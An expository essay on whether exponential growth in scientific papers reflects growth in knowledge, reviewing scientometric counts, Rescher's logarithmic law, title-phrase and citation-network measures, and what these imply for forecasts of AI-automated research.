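# Whether the growth of scientific literature measures the growth of knowledge, and what that means for forecasts of automated research

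## What is counted when science is measured

Scientometrics studies science by counting papers, citations, researchers and money. Papers are the easiest to count, and their number has grown enormously. Scholars disagree about whether knowledge has grown with it. Some think it has, some think knowledge has grown only linearly, and many economists think each new advance requires more research than the last. This disagreement affects forecasts of what will happen when AI systems do research, because those forecasts depend on an estimate of how much progress a given amount of research produces.

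Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers on arXiv, an online archive, often before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's own count as 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, about twice as many. The count can't show whether scientists learned twice as much in the second month, because at least four different things may or may not have doubled.

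### Four quantities

Documents are papers, preprints, books and patents. A submission count is a count of documents and nothing else.

Research effort means the inputs to research: researchers' time, money and, increasingly, computing power. Money is best divided by researchers' wages, so that a pay rise doesn't count as extra research.

Research produces results, or new ideas, such as a theorem, a measured constant, or a way to fit more transistors on a chip.

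Knowledge is what the scientific community holds once it has checked the results, thrown out the wrong ones and connected the rest.

The number of documents, the effort behind them, and the results they report can each change without the others. Gault (2026), a reporter at the technology site 404 Media, relays arXiv's complaint about "salami papers", several articles that researchers slice from one study. Splitting a study into four papers quadruples the number of documents but barely changes the effort and adds no results. AI tools that draft papers can have the same effect, though researchers also use AI tools to write code and work through large data sets, so some of the extra documents may well report extra results. Conversely, a team can spend ten years building a detector and publish one paper with one important number in it.

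The gap between results and knowledge is harder to see. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, illustrate it with plate tectonics. Before the middle of the last century, geologists tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth. They had plenty of findings, but no number of further papers in that framework would have added up to the discovery that continents move. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore separate production from progress. By their figures, 500 times as many papers were published in 2015 as in 1900. Effort has also grown. The number of people who have written a paper is rising faster than the number of papers, and research spending in the seven biggest funding countries went up fourfold between 2000 and 2021. They concede that progress has no clear, objective metric, so everyone in this debate uses countable proxies for it.

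### What would count as progress

Counting citations, or only papers in good journals, still doesn't measure scientific progress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) argues that such indicators ignore what the papers say. A heavily cited paper has certainly influenced its field, but it may have moved the field in the wrong direction. To judge whether a work advanced science, someone has to read it and compare its content with what the field already knew.

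Philosophers disagree about what counts as scientific progress. In *Scientific Progress*, Dellsén sorts their answers into four accounts. For Alexander Bird, science progresses when it accumulates knowledge, meaning true beliefs with good evidence behind them. Karl Popper and Ilkka Niiniluoto require only that theories get closer to the truth. On their account, the atomic theories of Dalton, Thomson, Rutherford and Bohr were progress because each improved on the one before, even though all were strictly false. Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan count problems solved, as judged by the field itself. Dellsén favours understanding, the ability to explain and predict more of the world.

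These accounts would produce different tallies from the same year of science. If statisticians establish that births outside Berlin's hospitals rise and fall with the local stork population, Bird would count a gain in knowledge, but Dellsén would count no gain in understanding. Einstein's 1905 explanation of Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny particles in a fluid, relied on a theory of heat that was still speculative, so Dellsén can credit it as understanding before Bird can credit it as knowledge. Nicole Oresme, in the fourteenth century, believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. For anyone who shared that belief, a theory of how the blood did so would solve a problem. Bird thinks this refutes the problem-solving account, and it is certainly a difficulty for anyone who wants to count solutions.

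Knowledge is also hard to count within each account. Newton's mechanics gives the orbit of Mars, which could count as one solved problem or as infinitely many, one for each moment at which someone might ask where the planet is. Niiniluoto scores truthlikeness from 0 to 1, but David Miller objected that restating two theories in a different language can reverse their ranking. Because the score can't exceed 1, its growth on any single question must eventually level off, even if the science is going well. Total truthlikeness could grow exponentially only if scientists kept multiplying the number of questions.

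### Three kinds of growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period, and exponentially when it gains the same percentage. Its growth is faster than exponential when that percentage keeps rising.

| Decade | Linear (adds 100) | Exponential (doubles) | Faster than exponential (×2, ×4, ×8, ×16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 300 | 400 | 800 |
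| 3 | 400 | 800 | 6,400 |
| 4 | 500 | 1,600 | 102,400 |

After one decade nobody could tell these apart, which is a reason to be wary of short data series.

Derek de Solla Price, the pioneer of scientometrics, thought that science obeyed the exponential law: as *Growth rates of modern science* (2020) recounts, he held that its rate of growth is always proportional to the size it has already reached. An earlier study with the same main title, *Growth rates of modern science* (2014), writes the law as

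y(t) = y(0) · e^(bt)

where y(0) is the starting quantity, t is time and b is the growth constant. The doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double, is then ln 2 / b, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. Papers that increase by a little under 6% a year double every 12 years, which is the doubling time that Narayanan and Kapoor cite.

Exponential growth is the only kind with a fixed doubling time. In the linear column, the first doubling takes one decade, the next takes two, and the one after that takes four. With faster-than-exponential growth, the doublings come closer together, as they have lately at arXiv, where monthly submissions took about eight years to double before September 2024 and two years after it. In the extreme case, each doubling takes half as long as the last (ten years, then five, then two and a half, and so on), so the times add up to twenty years,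 at which point the formula gives infinity. Real growth never gets there because some limit that the formula leaves out slows it first.

The number of papers can grow exponentially while important knowledge grows more slowly. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed that the number of important publications is about the square root of the total. If he is right, important publications still grow exponentially, but they double every 24 years instead of every 12, and a 500-fold increase in papers brings only a 22-fold increase in important ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "merely an alleged statistical regularity", and it should be treated as no more than that, but it illustrates how much more slowly knowledge could grow than the literature.

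### The unit decides the shape

In the exponential column, the number of doublings since the start goes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which plots as a straight line. That number is a base-2 logarithm, and statisticians often take logarithms of paper counts because a straight line is easier to fit than a curve.

The same scientific progress can look exponential, linear or slowing, depending on how it is measured. If a laboratory halves the error in a measured constant every decade, after four decades the error is one sixteenth of what it was. Precision, defined as one divided by the error, has doubled four times, which is exponential growth. The number of correct binary digits has risen by one per decade, which is linear growth. If the original error is set at 1 and closeness to the truth is defined as one minus the error, the score goes 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.88, 0.94, and progress seems to be slowing.

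*Growth Rates of Knowledge* (2022) reports that the number of distinct new phrases in paper titles, a proxy for the range of ideas in science, tends to grow linearly. It also cites an argument by Milojević that the space of ideas grows linearly, or else logarithmically with the number of publications. If papers grow exponentially, these descriptions are equivalent, since the logarithm of e^(bt) is just bt. So someone who says the literature is growing rapidly and someone who says ideas are growing slowly may agree on every fact. The phrase count does add information, because phrases can be counted and their number might have grown in some other way. But using it to measure knowledge still requires an argument that a phrase is a good unit of knowledge.

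A standard warning in measurement theory is that the ratio between two measurements can depend on the scale. If it is 90°F today and was 45°F yesterday, today's temperature is twice yesterday's in Fahrenheit but more than four times yesterday's in Celsius (32.2° and 7.2°). *Measurement and Measurement Theory* uses temperature to make the point that science has little use for statements whose truth depends on the choice of scale. Sometimes a better procedure fixes the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, the Mohs scale of hardness only ranks minerals by which one scratches which, while later methods such as the Vickers test put hardness on a scale where "twice as hard" means something.

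Knowledge can, at best, mostly be ranked, as the Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness. Physicists agree that Bohr's atom improved on Rutherford's, and Rutherford's on Thomson's. That ranking doesn't show how much each theory improved on the last, so the theories could be numbered 1, 2, 3 or 1, 10, 100. Telling whether growth is linear requires a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of knowledge, and calculating a doubling time also requires a true zero. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) states its conclusion in its title, but it also grants that the difficulty of measuring knowledge had left the question without a definitive answer. Claims that knowledge grows linearly or exponentially mean little until someone chooses a unit and justifies the choice.

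### Research productivity and the intelligence explosion

Economists mostly measure outputs with obvious units instead of knowledge itself. *Is Science Slowing Down?*, an essay about work by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, uses the number of transistors on a chip, which doubles about every two years, a growth rate of 35% a year. Research productivity is that growth rate divided by the research effort that produced it. If ten times as many researchers are now needed for the same 35%, research productivity has fallen by 90%.

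Measured productivity also depends on the unit. Suppose, for illustration, that the tenfold increase in researchers took twenty years. Over that time the number of transistors on a chip doubled ten times, growing 1,024-fold. Each researcher was then a tenth as productive measured by percentage growth per year, but about a hundred times as productive measured by transistors added per year. Economists prefer percentages because they want to explain economic growth, which they also measure in percentages. That is a decent reason when studying economies, but it doesn't automatically carry over to physics or medicine.

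Research productivity can fall without progress slowing. *science is getting harder* finds it ambiguous whether technology is advancing more slowly, but fairly clear that keeping up the pace takes more and more effort. Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, similarly distinguish measures per person, many of which show a slowdown, from totals, which are usually doing quite well.

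An intelligence explosion is progress in AI that keeps accelerating because AI systems do the research that improves AI. The argument is that better systems supply more research effort, which produces still better systems. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly research productivity falls as the systems improve. Economists write this relationship as an equation called the idea production function.

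Forecasters need to know how much harder research gets with each advance, because progress can speed up, hold steady or slow down even as research gets harder. Suppose each doubling of AI ability also doubles the research effort available, and the first doubling takes twelve months. If each doubling requires one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes under seven, and progress keeps accelerating. If each requires three times as much work, the second takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven, so progress keeps slowing even though AI is still improving. If each requires exactly twice as much work, every doubling takes twelve months and growth is exponential.

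Estimates from the history of science of how much more work each doubling of knowledge takes depend on the unit used to measure knowledge. Suppose the total effort ever spent on science doubles every decade. If knowledge doubles along with it, each doubling takes twice the work of the last, which puts the feedback loop of automated research on the line between speeding up and slowing down. If knowledge instead grows by one unit per decade, getting from 4 to 8 takes four decades and a sixteenfold rise in total effort, and the loop should die out. For AI, at least, the relevant unit is the amount of research work that the improved system can do. A forecaster who starts from counts of papers or title phrases has to convert them into that unit first, and neither count provides a conversion rate.

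## The case that knowledge grows exponentially along with the literature

If the average paper has always added about the same amount to knowledge, then knowledge has grown as fast as the literature. The case starts with Price's counts, although he was careful about what they measured.

### Price's two fields

Price (1951), in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, plotted running totals of papers in a broad field and a narrow one. For the broad field, physics, he counted the entries in *Physics Abstracts* from 1900 onwards. Between 1920 and 1937 the total followed an exponential curve almost exactly. The narrow field was the theory of determinants and matrices, a branch of algebra. Its total doubled every 11.8 years from 1760 until about 1880, then grew by roughly the same number of papers each year.

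Price found similar curves in British patents and the membership lists of learned societies, and the usual doubling time seemed to be ten or eleven years. At that pace, most of the literature is recent. If the literature grows exponentially at a rate b per year, the total so far is 1/b times the current yearly output. For a doubling time of eleven years, 1/b is about sixteen, so scientists publishing at the current rate could have produced the entire past literature in about sixteen years.

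Price explained the change from exponential to linear growth by comparing research to exploration. In unknown territory each discovery stimulates more discoveries, but on familiar ground people consolidate at a steady pace. As the research front moves on, it leaves some fields behind. Price also assumed that the number of papers in a year is proportional to the number of researchers, and rough calculations for recent years agreed. On that assumption, an exponentially growing field keeps recruiting, while a linearly growing one has a constant staff. This helps the exponential view, because individual fields can slow down while science as a whole doesn't, provided that new fields keep opening.

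Price counted every paper equally. He thought this was safe only while the mix of good and bad papers stayed the same, which he believed of his own period but doubted of earlier ones. He also noticed that outstanding advances by individuals didn't visibly change the curve, which makes it harder to use the curve as a measure of knowledge. Physicists worked out quantum mechanics in the mid-1920s, when the growth of *Physics Abstracts* was closest to exponential.

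Price didn't expect the growth to last. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), excerpted by Today in Science History, he warned that another hundredfold increase would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population". At one doubling every ten or eleven years, a hundredfold increase takes about seventy years. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books reported that Price thought the slowdown had already begun and saw the unmanageable literature and the worries about recruiting scientists as symptoms of it. The physicist David Goodstein agreed, and in *The Big Crunch* (1994) he dated the end of the expansion to around 1970.

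### Modern counts

The literature went on growing exponentially anyway. The Future of Life Institute's *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today* found that PhDs, patents and papers had all kept growing, and noted that Goodstein had relied mainly on American data. The most thorough counts come from Lutz Bornmann and his co-authors.

The 2014 *Growth rates of modern science*, by Bornmann and Rüdiger Mutz, used 38.5 million records from Web of Science, a commercial database, and the 756 million references in those papers. The number of records per year grew by 2.96% annually between 1980 and 2012, doubling about every 24 years. Sorting the references by the year of the cited work gave a series going back to 1650. That series grew by under 1% a year until about 1750, by 2 to 3% until the period between the world wars, and by 8 to 9% after that, doubling about every nine years.

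The same papers can give growth rates of both 3% and 8% because scientists prefer to cite recent work. References therefore under-represent old papers and make growth look faster than it was. For illustration, if the literature grew by 5% a year and a paper lost 3% of its citations with each year of age, counting papers through references would show growth of about 8%.

Database records can understate growth if the database leaves out fast-growing parts of the literature, as Bornmann and Mutz think Web of Science did. They can also exaggerate growth, because the database's owner adds journals that already existed. Bornmann and Mutz cite a study by Michels and Schmoch that found 34% more articles in Web of Science in 2008 than in 2000, but only 17% more after excluding the wider coverage. Those increases imply doubling times of 19 and 35 years.

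For the 2020 *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann and Mutz joined with Robin Haunschild and combined four databases: Web of Science, Scopus, Dimensions and Microsoft Academic. They used cumulative totals up to 2018 and filled the gaps before 1900 with statistical estimates, so the early figures are the least certain. Over the whole period the literature grew by 4.10% a year and doubled every 17.3 years. The rate changed several times, however:

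| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

Every rate in the table is slower than Price's doubling time of around eleven years, so that figure is not the universal constant he thought it might be. Around the time of the 1881 break, growth in the literature on determinants, which Price had studied, became linear. He attributed this to the field falling behind the research front, but a slowdown in the whole literature may be part of the reason.

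Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz also tested Price's expectation of saturation by fitting a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. For all publications together, a plain exponential fitted better. For the physical and technical sciences alone, the logistic curve fitted slightly better than the plain exponential, but exponentials with several changes of rate fitted much better than either. These data therefore show no sign of a ceiling, although an exponential whose rate may change every few decades is a much looser law than the one Price had in mind.

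### From papers to knowledge

Two arguments connect these counts to knowledge. The first is that each published paper contributes to knowledge. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz quote, defined a scientific contribution as "an offering that is accepted, however provisionally, into the common fund of knowledge". Referees and editors decide what gets accepted, so if they do their job, counting papers also counts contributions to knowledge.

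Papers contribute different amounts to knowledge, but knowledge can grow exponentially even if the average contribution shrinks. Suppose the number of papers per year grows by 5%, while the average contribution shrinks by 2% a year because journals accept more trivial work. The yearly addition to knowledge still grows by about 3% a year and doubles every 24 years. For knowledge to grow only linearly, the average contribution has to shrink as fast as the number of papers rises. At the growth rate since 1952, it would have to halve every 14 years, and the average paper of 2018 would contribute about one twenty-sixth as much as the average paper of 1952. Anyone who believes that knowledge grows linearly has to accept a decline of roughly this size, or choose a unit of knowledge that makes such a decline unsurprising.

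The other argument is that each result makes further results possible. A new instrument lets people take measurements that nobody could take before, and a new theorem goes into the proofs of other theorems. If the rate of discovery is proportional to the stock of knowledge K, then

dK/dt = bK

and the solution is an exponential. The word "proportional" is doing a lot of work here. If a fourfold stock of knowledge only doubles the rate of discovery, K grows with the square of time. That is faster than linear growth, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

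### Papers per researcher

Researchers today are not far more productive than researchers were a century ago, measured in papers per person. They should be if knowledge made further discovery proportionally easier, because they have so much more to build on.

Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers' Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, counted the papers that 41,427 scientists published in the first fifteen years of their careers. The scientists had all begun publishing between 1900 and 1998, and all had at least three initials, which made them hard to confuse with anyone else. Later scientists published more papers, but the number of co-authors rose faster. When each scientist's total was divided by their average number of co-authors, output per scientist had declined overall since the first half of the twentieth century, and since 1980 it had been flat or falling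 in most disciplines.

Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, extended this to scientists who started more recently and explained it with a formula: if N researchers write P papers with k authors each, the average researcher lists P × k / N papers. Ten people who each write one paper alone would list two each if they wrote the same ten papers in pairs, though nobody would have done more work. Leibel found that people who started publishing in the early 2010s had 22 to 46% more papers each than those who started in the late 1990s, depending on the field, but their papers also had 39 to 62% more authors. Across a range of methods for dividing credit among coauthors, output per person was flat in four fields and falling in the life sciences.

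The same holds in computer science, where the number of papers has grown rapidly. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) splits the growth in papers into growth in the number of authors and growth in papers per author, with each paper divided equally among its authors. Between 2022 and 2025, when AI writing tools spread, 98.9% of the growth on arXiv came from additional authors, so average output per author stayed nearly flat. Authors who published in both 2021 and 2025 raised their output by 41%, but many newcomers, who averaged a third as much, pulled the average back down.

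These results partly support the exponential view. They are evidence against the suspicion that the literature has grown because scientists split their results across more papers, since that should raise the number of papers per person. Fanelli and Larivière call the fear of a flood of sliced and trivial papers exaggerated at best. That goes slightly too far, because scientists could be splitting their results more while each paper takes more work, which could keep the number of papers per person from rising. Leibel cites a study showing that life-science papers had more figures and much more supplementary material in 2013 than in the early 1990s. The average paper may therefore contain more than it used to, though more figures don't necessarily mean more knowledge.

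Co-author counts are also an imperfect measure of how many people did the work. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) reports that weighted output per author fell by about 10% between 2000 and 2020, and suggests that gift authorship, listing people who contributed little, may be one reason. If so, dividing output by the number of listed authors understates how much each person who did the research produced.

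Incentives can raise the count in other ways. Research assessments in Italy and Spain led scientists there to publish more in international journals, and Leibel thinks this may explain why output per person seems to rise in those countries. The databases mostly index international journals in English, so they count more papers when scientists switch from regional journals to international ones, even if the scientists write no more than before.

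Still, the number of papers has grown mostly because the number of researchers has. *The Memory of Science* (2016) reaches the same conclusion for science generally, with papers growing by about 4% a year and the number of researchers by 4 to 6% between 1997 and 2012. Price had already suggested reading his curves as an index of scientific manpower, which would make the exponential growth of the literature mainly evidence of exponential growth in research effort. Merton's argument could still be right, but it needs separate evidence that the average paper has kept its value. Bornmann and Mutz themselves say it isn't clear that more publications mean more "actionable knowledge".

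### Costs that fall exponentially

A better kind of evidence avoids documents altogether. The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, keeps the Performance Curve Database, a collection of figures on what it costs to make one unit of various products. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used it to study 62 technologies and found that costs, adjusted for inflation, tend to fall exponentially, in beer and chemicals as well as computers. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked with a slightly different set of 66. Converted from their logarithmic rates, some of the results are:

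| Technology | Years of data | Average change in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 20 | −44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 17 months |
| Solar modules | 34 | −10% | 7 years |
| PVC | 23 | −7% | 10 years |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −2% | 35 years |
| Crude oil | 23 | no clear trend | – |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +14% | – |

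Many of the series are too short to establish an exponential on their own. Farmer and Lafond therefore took past years as starting points, forecast later costs from the five most recent yearly changes, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They made 6,391 such forecasts, up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as their model predicted, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data.

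The selection of technologies is a bigger problem. Both teams used whatever data they could find, and people are more likely to keep records of products that are improving. Even so, 13 of the 66 technologies showed no statistically clear improvement, and Farmer and Lafond left those out of their forecasts. Our World in Data, a site that publishes long-run statistics, says that most technologies, including bicycles and fridges, don't get steadily cheaper as manufacturers gain experience.

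It is also unclear what causes the costs to fall. Moore's law, in its general form, makes cost fall exponentially with time. Wright's law makes it fall with cumulative production x, as

cost = B · x^(−w)

where B and w are constants for each technology. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production has itself grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. If x grows as e^(gt), Wright's law gives a cost proportional to e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law again. The two forecast about equally well, but they mean different things. Under Wright's law the exponential improvement depends on an exponential increase in manufacturing, and if production merely held steady, costs would fall more and more slowly. So these curves are good evidence that the output grew exponentially, but not that it did so without exponentially growing inputs. Chips are a case in point, since the research effort behind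 them has grown enormously too.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) used curves of this kind to make a much larger claim. He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on 49 machines from the twentieth century. The number doubled every three years before 1950, every two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and about every year by 2001. Each technology, such as vacuum tubes or integrated circuits, eventually reached its limits, but engineers switched to another and the overall curve continued. Farmer and Lafond also cite studies in which computing improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so this part of Kurzweil's case has independent support.

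Kurzweil's step from computers to knowledge has much less support. In his model, W is "world knowledge", meaning knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computer power V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give dW/dt = cW, the equation from the previous argument, so W grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, W grows faster than exponentially. But Kurzweil never measures W. He infers it from computer power by assuming the two are proportional, so the fit between his curve and the machines can't show that knowledge grew in the same way.

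He goes further and says that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that progress in the twenty-first century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He gives no unit for this progress, only comparisons, such as that the nineteenth century had more technological change than the nine centuries before it.

A narrower version of the exponential case is well supported. Transistors, DNA sequencing and solar modules improved exponentially for decades by undisputed measures. But these improvements can't be combined into a growth rate for knowledge, because their rates differ too much between products. The literature grew about two-hundredfold between 1890 and 2013, based on the rates that Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz found. Solar modules became more than 2,000 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, while coal cost about the same in 2013 as in 1890, after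 adjusting for inflation.

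## The case that knowledge grows linearly while papers multiply

Rescher meant his square-root rule for publications that are merely important. For insights that change our picture of nature, he proposed a stricter law, that knowledge grows as the logarithm of information. If he is right, centuries of exponential growth in the literature have produced only linear growth in knowledge. Others have since tried to confirm this with data. François Chollet makes a similar claim, that science progresses linearly, which people cite in arguments about AI.

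### Rescher's logarithmic law

Rescher counts any correct statement as information, however trivial, and estimates the amount of information from the size of the literature. He defines knowledge as information that matters. He judges how much a new item matters by comparing it with the information people already have, so an addition ΔI to a body of information I is worth ΔI/I. In *Epistemetrics*, he names the law after the historian Edward Gibbon, who remarked that a year is perhaps a tenth of the life a twenty-year-old remembers, but only a fortieth of what a fifty-year-old remembers.

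Adding up these fractions gives, apart from a constant,

K = ∫ dI/I = log I

If information grows exponentially, as I = I₀ · e^(bt), then

K = log I₀ + bt

and knowledge increases by the same amount, b, every year. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher* gives this as a corollary of the law.

On this view, the pace of discovery depends on the percentage growth of the literature, not its size. Knowledge would grow twice as fast if the literature grew at 10% a year as it would at 5%. If scientists published the same number of papers every year, knowledge would grow as the logarithm of time, so each year would add less than the one before. Rescher expected this slowdown eventually, because no society can raise its research budget exponentially forever.

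Under the logarithmic law, doubling knowledge means squaring the amount of information, for example by going from a million papers to a trillion. Rescher writes that it takes only four times as much information, and the review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews repeats this. This usual summary understates the requirement, because a fourfold increase would be enough only under a square-root law.

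Rescher's argument for the law resembles twenty questions. Each further yes-or-no question adds one unit of knowledge about an object but doubles the number of possible descriptions. The argument works if knowledge consists of answers and information consists of all the combinations they allow. It's much less clear that journals fill up with such combinations. The literature might instead have grown because scientists were answering more questions.

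The logarithm also follows largely from the definition of significance. If a paper's value is its size divided by the size of the existing literature, the 1953 paper on the structure of DNA counts for less than an equally long paper from 1853, just because the literature had grown. The reviewer worried that Rescher's numbers rest on judgements of quality that nobody can quantify. He also doubted that progress always makes science more complex, since a new concept can remove a lot of old complexity.

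Rescher's own evidence is weak. He cites the fairly constant number of major awards, such as Nobel Prizes, but the prize committees' rules largely guarantee that. He also cites the size of textbooks, which can't grow much beyond what students can read. Another of his indicators, the number of specialties within a science, doesn't seem to grow linearly. The US National Science Foundation listed 90 specialties in physics in 1954 and 210 in 1970, an increase of 5.4% a year, which is about as fast as the literature grew.

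Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the principle on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The data mostly agreed with Rescher, and the number of contributors grew more slowly at higher levels of quality. In the early phases of both disciplines, however, a square-root law fitted better, and the return on additional manpower fluctuated a lot. Within mathematics, whether returns diminished also depended on what he counted, since they were constant or increasing when measured in new formulas, theorems and axioms.

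### Counting concepts in titles

In *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, Milojević (2015) measured the variety of concepts in article titles because anyone could count them. Her program removes general words such as "study" and "effect" and treats what remains between them as phrases of up to three words, such as "scanning tunneling microscopy". It then takes 10,000 phrases from one period, which requires about 3,000 articles, and counts how many are different. Every sample has the same number of phrases so that the count doesn't increase automatically with the number of papers.

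The method is sensitive to small numbers of articles from other fields. When Milojević replaced 1 or 2% of the articles in an astronomy sample with articles from another field, the count moved outside its normal range. A spike in the astronomy count for 1963 came from 46 medical articles in *The Lancet*, which the database had listed under the *Astrophysical Journal*.

She applied it to 440,000 articles in physics, 160,000 in astronomy and nearly 20 million in biomedicine. While the number of papers per year rose a hundredfold to a thousandfold, the number of distinct phrases per sample rose only by a factor of a few. The two didn't move together. Physicists published only a fifth as many papers during the Second World War, but the variety of their topics didn't shrink. In the 1970s the number of physics papers stagnated, yet variety grew faster than at any other time.

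Physics also shows that the choice of journals can mislead. The count barely changed in the first few decades of the twentieth century, when physicists developed relativity and quantum mechanics. Milojević attributes this to her physics data, which come only from American journals, while most of the founders of modern physics worked and published in Europe. Rapid growth began in the late 1950s, around the launch of Sputnik, and started to slow in the mid-1980s.

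In the OECD's *Quantifying the “cognitive extent” of science*, Milojević extended the method to all of Web of Science from 1900 to 2020. The count grew fastest in 1945–51 and 1958–65. From 2004 it grew more slowly, and in some years it stagnated, although the number of papers kept doubling every 15 years. Physics, astronomy and biology were still expanding, but chemistry, engineering, agriculture and the earth sciences seemed to have stalled, and medicine had been contracting since about 2009. She calls the long-run growth linear, but the two spurts and the plateau mean this is only loosely true.

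This doesn't show that knowledge grows linearly. A count of distinct phrases in a sample of 10,000 can't exceed 10,000, so it couldn't have grown exponentially for long, whatever happened to science. Suppose, for illustration, that every concept in a field is equally common. If there were 10,000 concepts, a sample would contain about 6,300 different ones. Doubling the number of concepts to 20,000 would raise the count to about 7,900, and two further doublings would raise it to about 8,800 and 9,400, so the count would level off even while the number of concepts grew exponentially.

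Some real concepts are much more common than others, and Milojević found that samples larger than 10,000 behaved the same way, so this effect is probably much milder in her data. But the ceiling remains, so the absence of exponential growth is uninformative. The spurts and plateaus are more interesting because the method could have shown a different pattern.

Another limitation is that the count measures how varied research is at one moment rather than a cumulative total, so a field that replaced all its topics with equally many new ones would show no change. A field that concentrated on one very productive problem would seem to shrink. In physics, articles by teams of more than 100 people covered only 35% of the field's range, but such teams may still be learning a great deal about a few subjects. Milojević says she doesn't equate the number of concepts with knowledge, but thinks linear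 growth fits better with the breadth of textbooks and graduate courses, which plainly haven't grown exponentially.

### Wikipedia

An encyclopedia might be a better proxy for knowledge than the literature, because its editors leave out most papers. *Growth Rates of Knowledge* tracks the English Wikipedia month by month. The number of articles grew rapidly until 2006, as editors imported material from existing sources, and has since grown slightly more slowly than linearly. A formula fitted to the later period gives about 252,000 new articles for 2023 and 247,000 for 2025.

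But Wikipedia's growth depends on how much work its editors do. The total number of edits has also grown linearly since 2006, so editors have done about the same amount of work each year. Wikipedia's nearly constant number of new articles each year is therefore weak evidence about science, where the amount of work has grown exponentially.

The papers that Wikipedia cites are more useful because they can be sorted by publication year. Up to 2000, their running total grew roughly with the square of time, so the number of cited papers published each year rose roughly linearly. The total therefore grew faster than linearly, but much more slowly than the literature. After 2000, the total grew more slowly still. Part of that slowdown may be due to delay, since editors typically cite a paper about eight years after it appears.

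### Knowledge as structure in a citation network

*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, by Huquan Kang and co-authors, attempts to measure knowledge directly. They used 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020, with 1.76 billion citations between them, and 7.6 million US patents from 1976 to 2020. For each year, they built the network of everything published by then and calculated its Knowledge Quantification Index (KQI).

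KQI measures knowledge as the order that citations bring to a set of papers. *Exploring the Disproportion Between Scientific Productivity and Knowledge Amount* (Fu, Kang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with four objects. Giving each object its own label of 0s and 1s takes two digits (00, 01, 10 and 11). If the objects form groups, those in a group can share part of their label, and the average falls to 1.5 digits. The first number is the Shannon entropy, the standard measure of information, and the second is the structural entropy, which accounts for the grouping. KQI is the difference between them, here 0.5 bits.

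In a citation network, the groups are lines of descent. For example, in a network of five papers, B and C each cite A, D cites both B and C, and E cites D, for a total of five citations.

Each paper's volume is the number of citations it has received, plus its share of the volumes of the papers that cite it. The calculation starts with the newest paper and works backwards. A paper with two references adds half its volume to each. No paper cites E, so its volume is 0. D has one citation and E adds nothing to it, so its volume is 1. B and C each have one citation and half of D's volume, so each has a volume of 1.5. A has two citations and the full volumes of B and C, so its volume is 5.

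Each paper then scores, for each of its references,

(V / rW) · log₂(rV′ / V)

where V is the paper's volume, r is its number of references, V′ is the volume of the paper it refers to, and W is the total number of citations. A paper without references descends from an imaginary source with volume W.

| Paper | Refers to | Volume | KQI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | imaginary source | 5 | 0 |
| B | A | 1.5 | 0.52 |
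| C | A | 1.5 | 0.52 |
| D | B and C | 1 | 0.32 |
| E | D | 0 | 0 |
| Whole network | | | 1.36 |

A scores zero because every other paper descends from it, so knowing that a paper descends from A doesn't help identify which paper it is. E scores zero because nobody has cited it yet.

The formula does not depend on what the papers say. Fu and colleagues think KQI still captures the traditional idea of knowledge as justified true belief, with a paper's references supplying the justification and later citations showing that people accept it as true. That reading of citations is generous, because scientists also cite papers to refute them, and the formula counts those citations the same way.

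Kang and colleagues calculated the KQI of publications from 1920 onwards, because earlier citations were too sparse. They fitted a straight line and an exponential to the first 70% of the years, and the straight line predicted the remaining years better, for both publications and patents. They also split the publications into 19 disciplines and 292 subjects and again found mostly linear growth, with occasional changes of slope. The changes tended to coincide with highly disruptive papers, which later authors cite without citing the work behind them. Kang and colleagues suggest that people have mistaken such local bursts for exponential growth.

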